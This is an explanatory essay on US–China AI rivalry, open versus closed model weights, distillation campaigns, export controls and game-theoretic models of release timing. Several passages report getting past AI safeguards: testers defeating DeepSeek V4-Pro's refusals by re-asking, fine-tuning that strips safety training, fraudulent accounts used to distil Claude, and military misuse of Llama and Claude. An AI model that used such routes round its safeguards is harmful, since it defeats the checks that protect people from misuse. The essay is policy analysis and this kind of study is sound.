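# US–China rivalry, closed AI models and international cooperation on the spread of AI

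## What do open, closed and diffusion mean, and what is being asked?

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military power. The leading American developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to their models and keep the inner workings private. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish many of their models for anyone to download. People who write about the rivalry often claim that it pushes governments and companies to keep their best models closed, and that it stops countries from cooperating over the spread of AI and its dangers. Both claims depend on terms that people in the debate use loosely.

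### Model weights and the ways to release them

The model behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models now have trillions of them. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust them until the model does well on vast amounts of text and other data. Training is slow and expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, put the weights at the centre of the argument over openness. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves.

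An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but most are less open than open-source software, which comes with everything needed to rebuild it. Most AI developers who publish weights hold back the training data and some of the code, so outsiders cannot reproduce their models from scratch. Some developers also attach licence terms that forbid certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms restrain anyone determined to ignore them, and point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work that the licence prohibited.

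A closed model stays with its developer. Any customers send requests over the internet to a hosted service, where the developer's computers run the model and return only the answer. Usually anyone who pays can have an account. Under restricted access, the developer admits only approved users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company gave it to trusted defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had anything comparable. Developers keep some systems entirely internal. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased, and developers may well hold stronger models that no outside catalogue includes.

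Some arrangements fall between open and closed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes staged release, controlled download for approved users, and hosting a model while its developer decides about releasing the weights. Its example is GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, some of whose staff helped to write the framework. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through a hosted service, and released the weights last. Axios, in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), reported that Z.ai had announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A company may therefore announce a model as "open" weeks before anyone can download it.

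### Why nobody can recall a released copy

Every download of an open model creates a copy that works without the developer. Even if the developer deletes the original file, people who have copies can keep using them and pass them on. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them after release. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk.

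Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for suspicious patterns, screen requests and answers with separate filtering programs, ban an account, fix a weakness for all users at once, or take the model offline. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and this is fragile. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best available methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Attackers do not all need the skill to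 do this, since one competent team can strip the safeguards and repost the model. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, although a user can still give the model the missing information.

The contrast between open and closed models is not sharp. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a closed model, and customers have used that to override its guardrails. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and considerable expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Many users also choose open-weight models because they can't be withdrawn. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can alter or discontinue it. If a ministry outside the United States depends on a hosted American model, the company can cut off its access, and the American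 government might do so through the company.

### Two meanings of "diffusion"

One meaning of diffusion is the spread of AI's benefits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. For people concerned with development, the problem is how to speed up diffusion through cheaper models, more computing power, better support for local languages and people who know how to use the tools. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asks for "fair access to compute and data" and for responsible openness. Tse and colleagues count benefit-sharing among the main reasons to publish model weights.

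In the other use, diffusion is something for governments to steer or stop. The concern is that chips, weights and know-how will reach a military rival or a criminal gang. This use covers export controls, which require a seller to get a licence before sending a technology abroad, and efforts to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures succeed if they keep the technology from reaching a particular place or delay its arrival.

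A single release can count as diffusion in both senses, which muddles the debate. When a Chinese company publishes a capable model, a start-up in Nairobi gains a tool it could not otherwise afford. In a joint report on Chinese models, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a fellow committee chairman see a deliberate strategy "to expand global dependence" and compare it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Both descriptions could be accurate. Governments can also want to restrict diffusion and promote it at the same time. In testimony to Congress in April, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, defended selective export controls and also warned that America's shortage of strong open-weight models cedes a channel of global diffusion to China. These positions are consistent because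 Washington would like China to have less American technology and the rest of the world to have more.

"Cooperation on diffusion" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean working together to bring AI to poorer countries, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers, or working together to keep dangerous capabilities away from third parties that threaten both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to the second kind when it calls managing the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. Rivals may not find these two kinds of cooperation equally hard.

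### Where the two countries stand

In early December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American and closed, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and about three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on a common capability index. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

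Other tests give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that lag for GLM-5.3 on hacking and related skills in October. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. The results differ partly because the tests covered different models, dates and skills. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "some months", and all of these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

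The split between open and closed models largely, but not entirely, matches the split between China and the United States. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as a hosted service, while Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have all published weights for some models. American companies mostly keep their best models closed and Chinese companies mostly publish theirs, but American companies are also ahead and have more money and computing power. Comparing the two countries alone therefore cannot show which of these differences explains their release decisions.

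### Two claims about cause

The claim that *rivalry leads to closure* is true if American developers would publish more of their best weights in a world where China was not a competitor. Nobody can observe that world, so the evidence has to be indirect. It could be a company or official naming China as the reason at the time of the decision, rather than in a later speech. It could also be a rule that sorts users by nationality or ownership instead of by what they mean to do with the model. Or a developer might tighten access after relations with Beijing change, with no new product or alarming test result to explain the decision.

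Timing alone is weak evidence that rivalry leads companies to close their models. OpenAI released GPT-4 only as a hosted service in March 2023, five months after the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This fits the claim, but the company's wish to charge for its product could also explain it. China's record also counts against the claim, because Chinese companies face the rivalry too and they published their weights. A defender could reply that only the leader has an advantage to protect. That may be right, but it narrows the claim to the models of whoever is ahead.

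Three other explanations compete with it, and profit is the most obvious. According to Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have bet that fees will recoup the enormous cost of data centres and training. Free copies of the same models would reduce that income whether the users were in China or the United States. If profit is the main motive, we would expect companies to sell to nearly everyone who can pay, and to give away mainly weaker models that do not compete with their paid ones.

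Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because it feared misuse. If that is the motive, restrictions should depend on a model's dangerous abilities and loosen once defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai's delay over GLM-5.3 fits the same pattern, and Z.ai, a Chinese company, is unlikely to be trying to preserve an American lead. Fear of misuse overlaps with rivalry, however, because the feared attacker may be a Chinese state hacking group. One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a developer would publish the weights once the world's software vulnerabilities had been fixed, knowing that Chinese competitors would still learn from them.

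Safety, in the narrower sense of preventing accidents and malfunctions, gives a developer reason to keep control of a model even when every user means well. Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and the original developer cannot force a fix onto copies it does not run. However, Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases the risk of AI systems escaping human control, compared with keeping the same model closed.

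The claim that *rivalry leads to less cooperation* needs a different kind of evidence. It would be supported if one government broke off talks over an unrelated quarrel, or refused an arrangement that would have helped both because the other stood to gain more. Evidence against it would include agreements reached while relations were bad, and proposals that failed for reasons that would also have stopped friendly governments from agreeing, such as the difficulty of checking compliance or domestic hostility to regulation of any kind. Rivalry might even give the two governments a reason to talk. Chan told a congressional committee set up to deal with competition from China that the two countries should consider common safety protocols and channels of communication where their interests overlap.

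Neither claim implies the other. A government can keep its country's models closed and still negotiate about accidents, or welcome open release and still refuse every meeting. Closure might make some bargains easier, because a promise to withdraw a dangerous model is credible only if the developer can still withdraw it.

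## Why would rivalry with China be a reason to keep models closed?

Americans who want to keep the country's best models out of China's hands usually reason as follows:

1. Frontier AI will give whichever country leads in it a large military and economic advantage.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the rival has them the same day.
3. Publication also undoes controls on chip exports, because the rival receives the product of the computing without needing the chips that did it.
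4. Nobody can take a release back.
5. A country in the race should therefore keep its best weights secret.

Hardly anyone disputes that releases are irreversible. The other steps are debatable, and so is the unlisted assumption that a developer can keep a model from China by not publishing it.

### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive by 2027 and be followed by AI far beyond human ability. He wrote that the first country to reach that more advanced AI would have "a decisive economic and military advantage", a phrase that Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quoted at the time.

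The essay's chapter on secrecy, *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), is mostly about theft, because the leading American labs had already stopped publishing their advances by then. Aschenbrenner pointed out that a model is a file, so a spy who copies it gets the result of everything the developer spent. He also wanted to protect "algorithmic secrets", the technical discoveries that make better models possible. He estimated that these could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, while chip controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He also thought the lead mattered for safety, because a year or two would give American developers some margin to get safety right, while a lead of only a month or two would force them to race.

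Aschenbrenner's precedent was the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Germany would not learn from them, and most resisted before giving way. The comparison is limited because American AI companies make their money by selling the public access to their models, whereas nobody was selling access to Enrico Fermi's measurements.

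*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, by contrast proposes guarding model weights chiefly against terrorists and other rogue actors. Between the great powers, it relies on deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. On this view, secrecy is partly a form of non-proliferation, and China could want it too.

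The labs' own statements are mostly about espionage and copying. War on the Rocks (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly described Chinese industrial espionage as a primary concern for leading labs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models through the hosted service, and warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that foreign labs could feed the copied capabilities into military and surveillance systems. These are reasons to protect a model that is already closed, but they don't show that Anthropic would publish its weights if China were not a competitor.

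### What a published model gives a rival

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military use. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Congress needed to pass the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open weights, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Meta's licence had barred military use, but within days of the Reuters report the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

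The episode supports the claim about access, since the researchers needed nobody's permission and Meta could not see what they were doing. But it is poor evidence that they gained an advantage. As Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* pointed out soon afterwards, the Llama model dated from early 2023, and by late 2024 China had several models of its own that matched or beat American ones. The PLA's researchers could have started from one of those.

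Chinese military researchers have used closed models too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that they had used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target. But keeping a model closed has a real benefit, because its developer can notice misuse. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described, and that only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its most capable classes of model. However, a company can only report the misuse it has found.

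In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecoms policy, published a report on open weights. NTIA endorsed much of the argument for closure in its chapter on foreign rivals, *Geopolitical Considerations*. A country such as China could take an open American model and save the cost of training, learn from its design, and run it on its own machines, where no American company could monitor its use. NTIA accepted that this might undercut controls on chip exports. It also thought that open American models would strengthen ties with allies and draw developing countries away from Chinese technology, and it judged the extra military risk from open weights to be unknown. The report's overall advice was that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", at least on the evidence then available (quoted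 in Dahlgren, 2024, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*).

One of NTIA's assumptions no longer holds. In 2024, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so publishing them gave Chinese developers something they lacked. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so Chinese developers would learn little from another middling American release. The argument for keeping models closed therefore applies mainly to the few frontier models that China cannot yet match.

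The claim about chip controls is also too strong. Published weights save a rival the computing used for training, which is enormous for a frontier model, but the rival still needs chips to run the model for large numbers of users and to develop its successor. Published algorithms or code save it less, because it must still do the training itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. Since chip controls are meant to give the United States more computing power than China, publishing algorithms could make those controls matter more.

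### How closed models leak

The obvious way for China to get a closed US model is to steal it. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated its own security at level 0. By his reading of the scale, a lab would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later essay, also judges that AI companies are far from having security that could withstand a determined government.

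Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, treated this weakness as a reason to publish. In an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and the models fit on a thumb drive. He said the big companies and America's adversaries would then have the best models, while start-ups and universities went without. But a risk of theft is still better for the United States than giving China the models outright, and a thief has less reason than a publisher to share them with everyone else. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing safety and not mentioning China.

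*Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that tighter security would greatly slow research, including research on safety. Secrecy can also make it harder to hire, since many talented researchers want to publish and build a reputation, and labs that don't share results repeat one another's work. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown would be worth accepting, because an American lead that grows at 90% speed is better than one that China can steal outright. No company would volunteer to slow down alone, so he wanted every lab to do it together, with help from the government. His argument depends on the security working, because if China could still get most of the secrets, the United States would have slowed its own research and kept little of its lead.

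Distillation trains one model on a stronger model's answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them. A customer can collect these through the hosted service, so guarding the file of weights doesn't prevent distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

American accusations have grown steadily since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI began investigating with Microsoft shortly afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Google later reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was attributing campaigns to seven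 Chinese labs. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba from May through July, or roughly 1.6 million a day, and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or roughly 0.9 million a day.

The US government made the broadest accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", and Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn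 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of distillation in June. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, responded in the state-run Global Times that distillation was common across the industry and that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder", as Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

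There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but how much they gained is harder to say. Anthropic's Jacob Klein called the improvement "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify it precisely. The three agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 may explain some of the mismatch, but it is still a reason for caution about the word "core".

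A closed model that anyone can pay to use will pass on some of its ability through distillation, so refusing to publish the weights protects less than it appears to. But the owner can respond by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts, and Anthropic said in October that early results showed its new safeguards cutting the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, closure will become more effective. Distillation also gives a worried developer a reason to go beyond withholding the weights and restrict who can use the model. Anthropic argued that the attacks also strengthen the case for export controls on chips, since distillation on this scale takes a lot of computing power.

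### The case for publishing as a strategy

Some people accept that the United States is in a race with China and conclude that it should publish more of its models. They expect much of the long-term advantage to go to the country whose models other people build on. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model, so they will adapt one that someone else has published. Over time, their software, skills and technical standards will fit that model and its successors.

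Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers had made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. It argues that a ban on American open weights would not slow China and would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. When OpenAI published two smaller models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise said he wanted the world to build on open AI from the United States.

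A military version of this argument comes from Dahlgren, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He pointed out that the Pentagon can run an open model on its own secure machines and hire any competent company to maintain it, whereas with a closed model it depends on the original supplier. He compared this to the US Army's choice of a new assault aircraft, where the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower, partly because the bidder had not met requirements meant to let other firms do the maintenance. He acknowledged that his evidence was preliminary.

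Downloads are a weak measure of influence, since many people who download a model never build anything with it. But the figures do show that a model can spread without being the best in the world, because Chinese developers won their share of downloads with models that were months behind the frontier. The United States could compete for the same users by publishing good models while keeping its best ones closed, so the cases for openness and secrecy conflict less than their advocates suggest. They do conflict over frontier models, where advocates of openness have to show that a few months' head start in winning developers is worth more than a few months' lead over China, which nobody has done.

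### Openness as a move in a race

Researchers have also treated the choice more abstractly, as a move in a race between developers. Bostrom worried that openness would shrink the leader's advantage. If making a very advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise ready, a developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead has to choose between safety and winning. The same applies to any precaution that makes a system slower or less capable. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the work. Bostrom also thought that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI, and he favoured openness about safety methods and goals.

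An earlier mathematical model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), suggests the same. Each team in the model chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. More teams and greater enmity between them can raise the chance of disaster, and so, surprisingly, can better information about one another's capabilities. None of this is specific to China, because if a crowded race is dangerous, an American developer has the same reason to withhold its work from another American developer.

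Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a team, which can be a company or a country, would choose to open its model. Each team has a starting position in scientific progress and either opens its model or keeps it closed. Opening helps a team, because outsiders fix bugs, build improvements and think better of the team, but it also moves the other teams forward. The race is winner-takes-all, so each team cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best competitor. A team therefore opens its model when it gains at least as much from doing so as that competitor does.

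Suppose a leader stands at 10 and a follower at 7. If the leader opens, it gains 1 and the follower, who has much to learn, gains 3, so the lead shrinks from 3 to 1. If the follower opens, it gains 1 and the leader, who already knows most of it, gains 0.5, so the lead shrinks from 3 to 2.5. The leader therefore stays closed and the follower opens. Mladenovic and her co-authors conclude that when everyone else is closed, the teams furthest behind have the most reason to open.

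This result closely resembles the split between American and Chinese developers, but nationality plays no part in it. A trailing American company would have the same incentive to publish as a trailing Chinese one. The follower publishes only because the model assumes that leaders learn little from followers. With two teams, the starting positions cancel out of the calculation, so being behind doesn't matter in itself. If a Chinese lab found a method that the Americans had missed, it too would have a reason for secrecy. The model also ignores revenue and misuse, both of which could produce the same pattern.

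*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models AI and software vulnerabilities as a game in which temporary secrecy does better than either extreme. Public release leads to a "Red Queen's race", in which everyone runs faster to stay in the same place, while a temporary gap in capability makes people better off. This result supports giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not keeping weights secret indefinitely.

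The conclusion of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) seems to contradict Bostrom's. Gan considers three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize, and it bears only a third of the extra risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. When the labs race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all of them, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the real danger; the 75% is an input borrowed from another group's example.

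Suppose that every lab publishes every finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and each lab's research adds to a danger that all of them share in full. The labs slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, even without a rule. Bostrom had in mind a looser openness, in which rivals catch up with one another but can still win with a last discovery of their own. Gan accepts that real releases fit this looser description. Labs release findings late and keep some research private, and either is enough to bring back part of the race.

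The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would receive the findings too. Gan notes that publishing only to American labs would require some limit on foreign access. Such a system would be closed to China and would require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share their best discoveries with one another.

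## Whom does keeping a model closed delay?

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, everyone outside the company has to wait for an equivalent. That includes China, which advocates of secrecy expect to delay, but also the hospitals and software maintainers that a hacker might attack. How long they wait depends on what else they can get. A government with spies and AI companies of its own may find something as good within months, while a hospital's IT staff may have to wait until somebody publishes a comparable model that the hospital can afford to run.

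### Three groups and four policies

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the good and harm from different ways of releasing a finished AI model that helps with both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a large criminal group, will look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the weights. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman, or build or download something similar. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

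The laboratory chooses between four policies:

- Controlled access: it keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- A defender-first window: it gives selected defenders the model now and publishes the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights: it publishes the weights immediately, with training to refuse harmful requests.
- Minimally restricted open weights: it publishes the weights immediately, with few safeguards.

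Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at some random time. Commey assumes that a group still looking for one is as likely to find it next month as it was last month. Lambda (λ) is the rate at which a group finds a substitute, written λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. At a rate of 1 a year the average wait is one year, and at a rate of 2 it is six months. The chance that a group is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

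### What release adds

Let q be the amount that the AI model would add to a group's abilities. If the laboratory withholds the weights, the group has a substitute after t years with probability 1 − exp(−λt), so its expected gain by then is q × [1 − exp(−λt)]. If the laboratory publishes the weights, the group has the full q from the start. Release therefore adds the difference:

q − q × [1 − exp(−λt)] = q × exp(−λt)

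The faster a group can find a substitute, the less it gains from release. Commey's baseline rates for finding one are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows what these rates imply after one year and adds a slower adversary for illustration.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
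| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% | 0.50q |
| Sophisticated adversaries (baseline) | 0.95 | 13 months | 61% | 0.39q |
| Sophisticated adversaries (slower) | 0.35 | 34 months | 30% | 0.70q |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | very long | near 0 | nearly q |

At the baseline rates, release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, because the adversaries would more often have found a substitute anyway. If the adversaries' rate drops to 0.35, they gain more than the defenders. Two people can therefore accept the same formula but disagree about release because one thinks secrecy delays China by years and the other by months.

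The table treats the AI model as equally useful to both groups. In Commey's baseline it is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), which brings the results after a year closer together, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. With those values, release helps adversaries more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that.

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from a model's release, since they have almost no other way to get the capability. So even if release helps defenders more than it helps China, it may still do harm overall by equipping amateurs. Commey thinks removable safeguards can be worth having because a casual attacker may not bother to strip them out, even though a state agency will. But that benefit could be short-lived because, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, a single competent team can repost the model without its safeguards.

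### When a head start works

A defender-first window tries to give defenders the capability without giving it to attackers. It works only if the selected defenders finish putting protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and before the laboratory publishes the weights. If defenders complete this work at a rate μ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

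[μ ÷ (μ + λS)] × [1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)]

The first part is the chance that the defenders beat the adversaries with unlimited time, and the second part adjusts for the deadline. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5). They succeed 42% of the time with a three-month window and 70% of the time with a one-year window. Even with unlimited time they would succeed only 72% of the time, because the adversaries sometimes get there first. If defenders instead needed two years on average and adversaries three months, defenders would succeed about 11% of the time with a one-year window, and a longer window would hardly help.

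Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was a head start of this kind, though without a promise to publish the weights later. According to Fasano and colleagues, the chosen defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, arrived within about five months. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair, and publishing the repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3, using about $1,000 of computing, could attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser by studying fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. Counting repaired machines would therefore measure a head start better than counting discovered flaws.

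### How much weight the model can bear

Commey also ranks the four policies by their overall effect on society, adding the benefits of wider access, the harm from opportunistic attackers, and a one-time penalty for irreversible release. At the baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of publishing safeguarded weights at once. Controlled access comes third. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum set in the calculation.

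The baseline values are assumptions, so Commey tried 2,048 other combinations. Safeguarded open weights did best in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges of values Commey considered plausible. Controlled access did best in only 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

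In the main set of combinations, the case for controlled access depended more on the harm assumed from opportunistic attackers than on how quickly capable rivals could find substitutes. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases when that harm was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38% when it was in the highest. It won 13% of cases with the adversaries that found substitutes fastest and 25% with the slowest. If this pattern holds in the real world, concern about opportunistic attackers is a better reason to withhold weights than concern about China, at least where the danger is an attack.

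This is a theoretical paper by one author, and nobody has measured the rates it depends on. Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which is a particular weakness when considering China, because one open release from a Chinese company can supply both on the same day. The formula can account for this. If the baseline rates covered only the other routes to a substitute, and an equally good foreign model appeared after six months on average, the gains from an American release after one year would fall to about 0.05q for sophisticated adversaries and 0.07q for defenders. Defenders would still gain more, but neither group would gain much, and withholding the weights would matter less to both.

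The calculation also leaves out economic competition, which is much of what worries people about the race. Commey asks what happens after someone has built an AI model, and counts a rival's gain as harmful when it leads to attacks. A Chinese company that used the published weights of an American model to build a better successor, and took American customers, would cause no harm of that kind. Someone who wants to preserve an economic lead could therefore accept all of Commey's results and still oppose release.

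### How long a lead lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the easiest thing to measure. In July 2026 AISI put it at four to seven months for hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and a closed model from almost seven months earlier in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI gave less weight to the network result because it came from fewer tests.

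The lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, comparable to an American model from the previous December in overall ability, but to one from February in hacking. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026. Raschka calculated lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, and 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. These figures don't show the lag narrowing steadily.

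Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest. AISI and CAISI tested it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, K3 had to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, into a working attack. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

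The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so AISI and CAISI judged that it could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary and don't estimate the lag in months.

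The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a company that trains on their answers may collect few examples of the most dangerous skills. If so, keeping a model closed and filtering its answers well would delay a rival most in the skills where delay is most valuable. AISI and CAISI did not test this hypothesis.

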